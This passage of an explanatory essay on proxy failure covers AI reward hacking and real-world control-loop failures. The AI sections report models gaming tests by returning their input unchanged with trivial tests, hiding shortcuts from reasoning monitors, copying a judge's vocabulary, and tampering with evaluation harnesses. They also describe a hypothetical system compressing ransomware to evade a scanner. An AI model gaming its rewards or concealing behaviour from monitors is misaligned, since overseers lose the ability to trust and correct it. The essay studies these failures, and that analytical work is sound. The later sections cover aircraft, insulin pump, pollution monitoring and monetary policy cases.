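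All these results come from an exact calculation of the best behaviour for each horizon. The researchers also trained neural networks by trial and error, running each method ten times. Ordinary training again produced systems that blocked the camera, while one-step training produced systems that didn't.

To test whether the one-step systems had just never come across the trick, the researchers started one-step training from a network that always blocked the camera. The network stopped blocking the camera and pushed in a single box, after about as many steps as it takes to learn the task from scratch. So the method changes what the training reinforces as well as what the system happens to try.

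### Tests that are easy to pass

In the second task, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, takes only two steps. It first reads a programming problem and writes ten tests for it. Then it writes a program, and its reward depends mainly on how many of its own tests the program passes. A separate language model checks that each test is valid and gives the correct answer, but not whether the tests cover the problem. The model under training can therefore help set the standard its program has to meet.

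The researchers used 1,149 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. Each problem came with ten to twenty reliable tests that the model never saw, and the results on these tests were the true reward. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers instructed it to behave like a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They admit that this instruction probably affected what the model tried during training.

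Ordinary and one-step training used the same rewards. In ordinary training, the reward for the program also reinforced the tests that made the program easy to write, whereas one-step training rewarded the tests only with the checker's rating.

For the first 300 to 400 training steps, both methods improved the model's programs, but the tests it wrote already differed. One problem was to write a program that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a string. After ordinary training, the model tested its program only on single words and an empty string. After one-step training, it also tested the program on whole sentences, single letters and a string containing just a space.

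By about 500 steps, ordinary training had taught the model a blatant trick. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote a program that returned its input unchanged, and its tests were one test repeated ten times, using a list that was already in order. The reward included a small penalty for long programs, so leaving out the sorting saved eight characters and raised the reward by 0.016. Later, the model usually wrote a program that returned a constant, and again repeated one test ten times. After one-step training, the model wrote a program that sorted the list.

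The table compares the two methods on both tasks. The figures for Camera Dropbox follow from its rules and leave out the small penalty per step.

| Task and training | Typical behaviour | Measured reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera Dropbox, ordinary | Blocks the camera, pushes in both boxes | 2 | 0 |
| Camera Dropbox, one-step | Pushes in one box | 1 | 1 |
| Test-writing, ordinary | Repeats a trivial test | Higher | Lower |
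| Test-writing, one-step | Writes varied tests, solves the problem | Lower | Higher |

The test-writing result held across ten runs of each method. Anyone choosing between the methods by measured reward would pick the wrong one in both tasks.

One-step training doesn't protect against tricks that fit into one step. In the second step, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues think such tricks are usually easier to detect, but detecting them depends on steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate.

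The researchers also designed both tasks so that a trick would be available and profitable. In a further experiment, ordinary training failed to find one. Two systems bid against each other in a series of auctions, and they could have made large profits by taking turns to win at very low prices. They tried several ways of coordinating, including opening bids that signalled how much they were willing to pay, but eventually went back to bidding up to their limits, just as they did under one-step training. The researchers suspect a problem with the learning setup. The result still shows that training may not settle on a profitable trick, even with a long horizon.

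Farquhar and colleagues published MONA in early 2025 but didn't recommend it for the systems of that time. They thought that developers could still find and fix most tricks by monitoring, and that MONA wasn't worth the loss of performance. They were concerned about later systems whose tricks people might not recognise.

### Training against a monitor

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, usually with the help of another model, to catch shortcuts such as exploiting a flaw in a test. As long as developers only observe the reasoning, it works like a thermometer that isn't connected to a furnace. If training penalises the model for reasoning that mentions shortcuts, the reasoning becomes the sensed variable in a feedback loop. The model can then lower the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and writing about them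 less changes the sensor's reading without reducing the shortcuts.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a case in which Google had done this by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts reached a model's written reasoning during training. According to the accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of the training, while features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

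These figures measure different things, and the 61% is easy to misread as a fall in the number of shortcuts. Suppose the model had taken 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the change in the features of its solutions. It would have left about 11 of the first 100 unmentioned and about 46 of the later 126, so the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Most of the improvement in the reading would therefore have come from the model writing less about its shortcuts. A developer who watched only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

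Google analysed one small training run after the fact rather than conducting a controlled trial, and the run didn't contribute to any model it released. In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the process that set the reward, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the most likely cause of the drop in mentions. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in suspicious solutions, since training can teach a model to take more shortcuts whether or not anyone penalises its reasoning.

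Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. The blogger thezvi, in a review titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, thinks practices like Google's have not yet put enough pressure on written reasoning to degrade it much. But thezvi also says monitoring is getting harder for other reasons, possibly including indirect pressure.

Farquhar and colleagues compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones. In their hypothetical example, a system trained to make money learns to send ransomware, and a scanner detects the malicious code. If the developers use the scanner's alarms as a training penalty, the system may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The developers would have been better off reading the alarms without training on them.

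### Loops that change only text

A feedback loop can exploit a faulty score without changing a model's weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), an early demonstration, one language model repeatedly graded an essay and commented on it, and another revised the essay in response. The grader's scores diverged from the ratings that people gave the same essays. Each draft stayed in the text the models read, so each round built on the last. The effect depended on the size of the model and on how much of the conversation the two models shared.

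An exploit in a reusable prompt can affect every later task, whereas one in a conversation like this may affect only one essay. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, for example, a judge checked the reasons that a production system gave for its decisions. A revised prompt copied the judge's vocabulary and raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% with no gain in precision.

The reading gap therefore grew by about 57 percentage points while the goal shortfall, as far as precision measures it, did not change. This isn't overoptimisation in the strict sense, because nothing got worse. Vansh Wahi, who reported the case, also mentions an incident that did cause harm, in which incorrect labels in the data led the process to delete correct compliance rules from a prompt. Neither case shows how true performance changes as the pressure rises, since each is a single event rather than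 a series of measurements.

Prompts have one advantage over weights: people can read them. A reviewer can compare two versions, notice that the new one is full of phrases that the judge scores highly, and restore the old one. Wahi adds that a readable change can still have unpredictable effects, because a single line may alter the system's behaviour more than a page of additions. The review also has to happen before later revisions build on the bad one. Some agents improve themselves by rewriting the code that runs and evaluates them. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) report in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* that changes which compromise the evaluation occur in real runs and often persist in the best agent's line of descent.

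## Observed cases in aircraft, medicine, pollution control and monetary policy

Experimenters who train a system against a faulty score usually know where the fault is and can repeat the training without it. When a control loop fails in everyday use, investigators have to work backwards from flight recorders, medical notes or official statistics, and several things have often gone wrong at once. Such cases are therefore weaker evidence about causes, but they involve faults that nobody designed for an experiment.

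### One nose-down command or many

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle rose above a threshold while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

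On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one from the take-off run until the recording ended. A repair company had most likely miscalibrated the left sensor, and an engineer had fitted it the day before the crash.

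The reading gap therefore stayed the same throughout the flight, while the danger grew with each command. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), recommendations from the US accident investigators, describes how this began. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots raised it again by moving the stabilizer the other way with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. This reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later because the reading was still too high.

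KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots. The captain kept control for most of the flight by almost fully reversing the commands. After the first officer took over, the nose-up inputs became shorter than the automatic commands, and the stabilizer moved gradually toward its nose-down limit. The force needed on the control column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75.

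The accident shows the difference between acting once on a faulty reading and acting on it repeatedly. In the original design, one command could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, out of a possible 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction. After flight tests, Boeing raised the maximum per command to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. This reduced the number of uncorrected commands needed to move the stabilizer to its nose-down limit from seven to two.

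The stabilizer might have reached its limit even if the pilots had reversed most of each movement. Suppose it starts in its neutral position, each command moves it 2.5 degrees, and the pilots reverse 2 degrees (80%) of that before the next command. The first command takes it to 2.5 degrees, the second to 3, the third to 3.5, the fourth to 4, and the fifth to its limit.

MCAS had something close to integral action. FAA (2020), a review by the US aviation regulator, notes that each command moved the stabilizer by a set amount regardless of where it already was. A loop like this stops only when its reading is satisfactory. If the threshold were 10 degrees, a sensor reading 21 degrees too high would fall below it only once the true angle was below −11 degrees, and an airliner can't hold its height at such an angle. As in the simple thermostat, the loop can go wrong only so far, but the aircraft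 would crash long before reaching that limit.

### The flight before the crash

The same aircraft had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta the previous evening with a different crew and the same 21-degree error. The captain noticed that the stabilizer was moving by itself and used two cutout switches to disconnect its electric motor. KNKT says the crew took about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations of MCAS, to find this solution. When the captain reconnected the motor a few minutes later, the nose-down movements resumed almost immediately. The captain disconnected it again, and the crew flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the stabilizer with a hand-turned wheel.

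This flight was an accidental experiment, because the sensor was wrong throughout but the aircraft was much easier to control when MCAS could not act on the reading. The comparison with the next day's flight is harder to interpret, because the crews differed in more than their use of the cutout switches. The earlier crew had a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, who warned the captain that the aircraft was diving.

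On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Shortly after take-off, its left sensor had begun to read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The flight had far fewer automatic commands than the Lion Air flight. According to the NTSB, the captain only partly reversed the first command and fully reversed the second, which left the aircraft out of trim. The crew then seem to have disconnected the motor and later reconnected it, after which another command pushed the nose down. The number of commands is therefore a poor measure of danger by itself, because the danger also depends on how much of each movement the pilots fail to reverse.

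### What the safety assessment considered

Boeing had assessed the hazard of MCAS activating when it shouldn't and classified it as "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" and didn't require the most detailed forms of analysis. KNKT found that the assessment had not considered repeated activation caused by a false reading. Engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation during development but judged it no worse than a single activation because they assumed pilots would reverse each movement.

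That conclusion follows from the assumption. If the pilots fully reverse every command, the stabilizer is back where it started before the next one, and 26 commands are no more dangerous than one, apart from the extra work. But if they reverse only part of each command, the uncorrected movements add up. An assessment of one command can't distinguish between these cases, because the difference appears only from the second command onwards.

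The simulator tests also left out much of what a false reading does. Boeing's testers moved the stabilizer directly, as MCAS would have, and the NTSB points out that they never fed a false angle into the system. On the real flights, a stall warning shook the captain's control column and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. The pilots had to work out what was wrong while dealing with these alarms, and their manuals didn't mention MCAS.

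The two investigations differ on how thoroughly Boeing tested the larger movement. NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after Boeing revised MCAS and found no reason to change its classification. KNKT says that the simulator tests never included the full 2.5-degree stabilizer movement. Both agree that the classification depended on pilots responding quickly and correctly.

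Faulty readings of this kind were rare but foreseeable. Boeing told the Indonesian investigators of 25 false or genuine stall warnings on 737s over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, or about one per 10 million hours. Most were due to angle-of-attack sensor failures. A rare error can do a lot of damage because a control loop may act on it many times before anyone finds the fault.

The FAA explains that the redesigned software uses both sensors, activates only once each time they detect a high angle, and can't activate again until the angle has returned to a low value. It also stops moving the stabilizer while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose. Comparing the sensors makes a false activation less likely, and the other changes limit how much harm can accumulate if one happens anyway. With only two sensors, the controller can't identify the faulty one by majority,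 but it can detect that they disagree and refrain from acting.

The flight records show that MCAS kept acting on a false reading. They can't show how much each contributing factor mattered, since the crashes also involved a lack of training, confusing alarms and, at Lion Air, a badly calibrated spare part. They also don't show that repetition is dangerous in general, since the previous crew kept the aircraft flying by repeating their corrections until they found the switches.

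### A painkiller and an insulin pump

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower their blood glucose, but too much can lower it dangerously. An automated insulin delivery system measures glucose under the skin with a continuous sensor and adjusts a pump accordingly. The painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) can make some of these sensors read too high. The sensors produce an electrical current through a chemical reaction involving glucose, and the drug adds to the current by reacting at the same electrode.

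Matsuyama, Meiri and colleagues (2025), in *Interference of Intravenous Acetaminophen with Continuous Glucose Monitoring System*, describe a seven-year-old boy who received intravenous acetaminophen after surgery to remove his appendix. An hour after the first dose, his blood glucose was 95 milligrams per decilitre, but his glucose sensor showed 171. The difference lasted more than two hours.

The researchers analysed six doses that started at least two hours after the boy had last eaten or received a large dose of insulin. The sensor's reading peaked about 29 minutes after each dose started, when they estimate it was 55 to 114 mg/dL too high. They had no blood test at the peak, so they assumed that blood glucose changed at a steady rate between tests. The errors were larger at lower blood glucose, when extra insulin is most dangerous.

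The doctors switched the pump to manual mode whenever they gave the drug, so the case does not show how the sensor error would have affected automatic insulin dosing. They returned the pump to automatic mode as the error faded, and the boy's glucose never fell too low. The case shows that the sensor can be badly wrong, but harm to a patient whose pump stays in automatic mode is still only a prediction.

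A simple calculation shows why the doctors were worried. If a controller aims for 120 mg/dL and gives enough insulin to remove all the excess it detects, a reading of 171 would lead to a dose meant to lower glucose by 51. The boy's true level, already below the target at 95, would then fall to 44. Real pumps limit their doses and account for insulin that is still working, so the calculation shows the direction of the risk but not its size.

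Insulin takes time to work, which creates a further risk, similar to the one with MCAS. If the reading stayed high after a first dose, a controller that ignored that dose would give another before the first had taken full effect. Tracking the insulin already given prevents much of this repetition, but it doesn't correct a false reading, so the controller may still give an unnecessary first dose.

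Newer sensors can be much less sensitive to the drug. The table uses the boy's results and results from earlier studies that Matsuyama and colleagues cite.

| Sensor | Dose of acetaminophen | Increase in the reading or in its error (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian REAL-TIME | 1 g by mouth | 21 |
| Dexcom G4 Platinum | 1 g by mouth | 30 |
| Dexcom G6 | 1 g by mouth | 3.1 on average |
| Guardian 4 | 15 mg per kg of body weight, into a vein | 55 to 114 at the peak |

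The rows don't rank the sensors fairly, because a dose into a vein produces about twice the blood concentration of a dose by mouth, and the last row comes from one child. But the two Dexcom models were tested with the same dose by mouth, and the average effect on the newer one was about a tenth as large. *Implementation of Continuous Glucose Monitoring in the Hospital* attributes such improvements to a membrane on the G6 that keeps interfering molecules off the sensor's surface.

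*Monitoring of Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* says that the G6 prevents the problem at acetaminophen doses of up to 1 gram every six hours. It adds that, to its authors' knowledge, studies have tested this only with oral doses, and that the higher peak from an intravenous dose may still raise the reading. So a hospital can't assume that a sensor is safe with intravenous acetaminophen because it is safe with oral doses.

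An earlier review, *Artificial Pancreas or Novel Beta-Cell Replacement Therapies*, reports an error of up to 3.3 millimoles per litre (about 59 mg/dL), which it considers most dangerous when glucose is already near the bottom of the normal range. It notes that forbidding the drug is also an imperfect solution, because patients would have fewer ways to control pain.

*Dynamic Interference Testing* warns that calibrating a sensor while a substance is raising its reading may make later readings too low. Suppose the boy's carers had entered the true value of 95 when the sensor showed 171, and the sensor had then subtracted 76 from every reading. Once the drug wore off, a true glucose of 180 would appear as 104, and the pump would give too little insulin. Regular calibration usually corrects sensor drift, but here it would replace an error lasting a few hours with one lasting until the next calibration.

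The aircraft's sensor was wrong because of a bad repair, and the sensor under the boy's skin was wrong because of a drug he needed. Neither sensor had any connection to anyone's interests.

### Pollution monitors within reach of those they judge

Officials whose careers depend on a pollution reading can cause errors in it themselves. In 2016, environmental officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into the air inlets of monitoring stations, which filtered out some of the pollution before it reached the instruments. The next year, a court convicted seven people and sentenced them to prison terms of less than two years.

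The convictions prove that officials interfered with the sensor, but they don't show much about how common this was, because only people who get caught are convicted. The stations sent their readings to the national government automatically, which made it harder for local officials to change the numbers afterwards but didn't protect the air inlets.

China's introduction of those automatic stations gives a better guide to the scale of the problem. Before then, local governments collected and reported the data, and they had an interest in reporting clean air. Cities automated their monitors on different days. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared the pollution each city reported just before and just after its own date, a method called regression discontinuity. If nothing else changes suddenly on that date, a jump in reported pollution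 must come from the new way of measuring.

Reported concentrations of PM10 (particles less than about a hundredth of a millimetre across) rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. The air is very unlikely to have become a third dirtier in each city just as its monitors changed, so the rise implies that the old reports were about 26% below what the new system would have shown. Some of that difference could be due to the instruments rather than dishonesty, so the result is a better measure of the old system's total bias than of cheating.

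The false readings also affected the public. Greenstone and colleagues found that online searches for face masks and air filters increased after automation. People had apparently been buying too little protection because the official figures made the air seem cleaner than it was.

Automatic monitors can also reduce air pollution. In *Informed Enforcement*, Axbard and Deng (2024) studied how local officials responded to them. Official cut-offs partly determined how many monitors each city received, so they could compare otherwise similar cities with different numbers of monitors. They found that monitors led officials to enforce pollution rules more strictly against nearby firms, and that air pollution fell. The effects were stronger where officials had less room to manipulate the data and where their own prospects depended more on performance.

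Even honest enforcement can widen the reading gap if officials concentrate it near the monitors. Suppose a city has four districts of equal size with equally dirty air, and the only monitor is in one of them. If officials reduce pollution there by 20% and do nothing elsewhere, the reading falls by 20% but the city's average falls by only 5%. The goal shortfall has shrunk, but the reading gap has grown because the monitor now understates the city's pollution.

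Officials can therefore respond to a pollution target by cleaning the air, by cleaning it only where it is measured, or by changing the measurement. In the earlier model of a controller with access to its own sensor, making one response harder shifted effort to the others. Automation seems to have had that effect in China, where it made false reporting harder and enforcement more attractive.

People can also influence a measurement through timing, without touching the instrument. In the United States, many monitors used to enforce the Clean Air Act recorded particle pollution only once every six days, on a schedule published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) compared monitored and unmonitored days at the same places using satellite data, which are available even when the ground monitor is off. Monitoring on a six-day cycle falls on a different day of the week each time, so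 differences between weekdays and weekends can't explain the difference he found between monitored and unmonitored days.

Air pollution was about 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The difference was larger when a city was more likely to break the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. The study can't identify every polluter who changed its behaviour, and a satellite measures particles in the whole column of air rather than at street level.

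If pollution is 100 on the monitored day and 101.6 on each of the other five days, the true average is 101.3. The official average would be only about 1.3% too low, compared with about 26% in China before automation. The two figures measure different things, but the contrast makes sense because American polluters had to reduce real pollution for a day to affect the reading, whereas Chinese officials could simply report a lower number.

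The American case also shows that the remedy depends on the cause. Measuring every day, or on unpredictable days, would remove the advantage of cleaning the air on particular dates. Guarding the monitors more closely would not help, because nobody was interfering with them.

### British money targets

The proxy failed differently in monetary policy, where statisticians could count the money correctly and the figure could still stop indicating what policymakers wanted to know. In the 1960s, British data seemed to show a stable relationship between the amount of money in the economy, people's incomes and interest rates. If that relationship had lasted, the Bank of England could have influenced total spending by controlling the growth of money.

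In 1971 the Bank of England removed its ceilings on bank lending and planned to rely more on interest rates. Banks began to compete for deposits and loans, and M3, a broad measure of money that included most bank deposits, grew much faster than the earlier relationship predicted. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank, had this failure in mind when he wrote the sentence now known as Goodhart's law.

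The British government announced its first money target in 1976. From 1980, Margaret Thatcher's government made targets for a version of M3 the centre of its plan to reduce inflation. The target range for growth in 1980–81 was 7% to 11%, but M3 grew much faster. Judged by M3 alone, policy would have seemed much too loose, yet inflation fell sharply over the next few years. The government suspended the target in 1985.

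Money growth can also be a misleading guide to total spending when velocity changes. If the money supply rises by 15% while velocity falls by 8%, total spending rises by only about 6%, because 1.15 × 0.92 ≈ 1.06. A policymaker who assumes constant velocity would expect spending to rise by 15% and would tighten policy too much.

There is good evidence that British banks changed their behaviour in response to the authorities' rules, as Goodhart's explanation requires. From 1973 to 1980 the Bank of England intermittently used a scheme called the corset, which penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks responded by arranging for companies to borrow in ways that didn't add to the banks' deposits, so lending continued but less of it appeared in M3. When the Bank abolished the corset in 1980, much of this business returned to the banks and M3 jumped, though the underlying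 amount of lending had changed much less.

The rival explanation is financial deregulation. The 1971 reforms made it easier and more attractive to keep money in banks, and reforms in 1979 and 1980 removed the corset and the controls on moving money abroad. Banks also started to compete with building societies for mortgages. These changes would alter how much money people held at a given income even if nobody were targeting the money supply. The timing gives this explanation some support, because the relationship between money and income failed before the government published a target.

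But timing can't separate the effects of deregulation from those of the new form of control, because the two arrived together. The 1971 reforms removed direct controls partly because the Bank expected interest rates and the money statistics to guide policy instead. There is also no equivalent of the comparison between Chinese cities that automated on different days, because no similar economy went through the same reforms without its policymakers paying attention to money.

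The corset is the best evidence for Goodhart's mechanism because banks changed their behavior to avoid a specific penalty and changed it back after the penalty was removed. Deregulation probably better explains the slower and longer-lasting changes in velocity. The early 1980s don't fit a third explanation, that control worked so well that the correlation disappeared, as with Friedman's thermostat, because the authorities repeatedly missed their targets and so weren't holding money growth steady.

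### Proxy failure

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, propose a single mechanism for many such cases. A regulator that can't observe its goal directly rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. The agents then have a reason to raise the proxy by any available means, including those that don't advance the goal. According to John and colleagues, this pressure tends to make an imperfect proxy a worse approximation of the goal, which they call proxy failure.

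The regulator doesn't have to be a person or an institution. John and colleagues apply the idea to neuroscience, economics and ecology, and treat Goodhart's law and the cobra effect as examples of it. When a school system rewards teachers for test scores, the teachers may prepare students for the test at the expense of their wider education. Peahens act as the regulator when they choose males by their tails, and males with impressive tails have more offspring whether or not they are healthier.

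The pollution cases fit this account well. In China, the national government was the regulator, the reported concentration was the proxy, and local officials were agents who could change it. British banks under the corset also fit. The 737 MAX and the insulin pump do not, because no agent gained anything from the false reading. Proxy failure therefore describes one important way that gaps between proxy and goal grow, but a controller can also miss its goal badly without it.

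A serious objection is that "whenever" makes the claim too strong. Pressure on a proxy can improve the goal, sometimes more than it harms the proxy. For example, Chinese officials with automatic monitors enforced the rules more strictly, and the air became cleaner. If the claim is only that there is some pressure towards a worse proxy, it is hard to imagine an outcome that would contradict it, since other pressures can always explain why the proxy held up.

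John and colleagues partly anticipate this by noting that proxy failure is often only partial and by discussing what limits it. Their mechanism makes firmer predictions once someone specifies how difficult each response is for the agents. If falsifying readings becomes harder while cleaning the air stays as difficult as before, officials would be expected to falsify less and clean more. The Chinese studies found roughly that, and the opposite result would count against the account.
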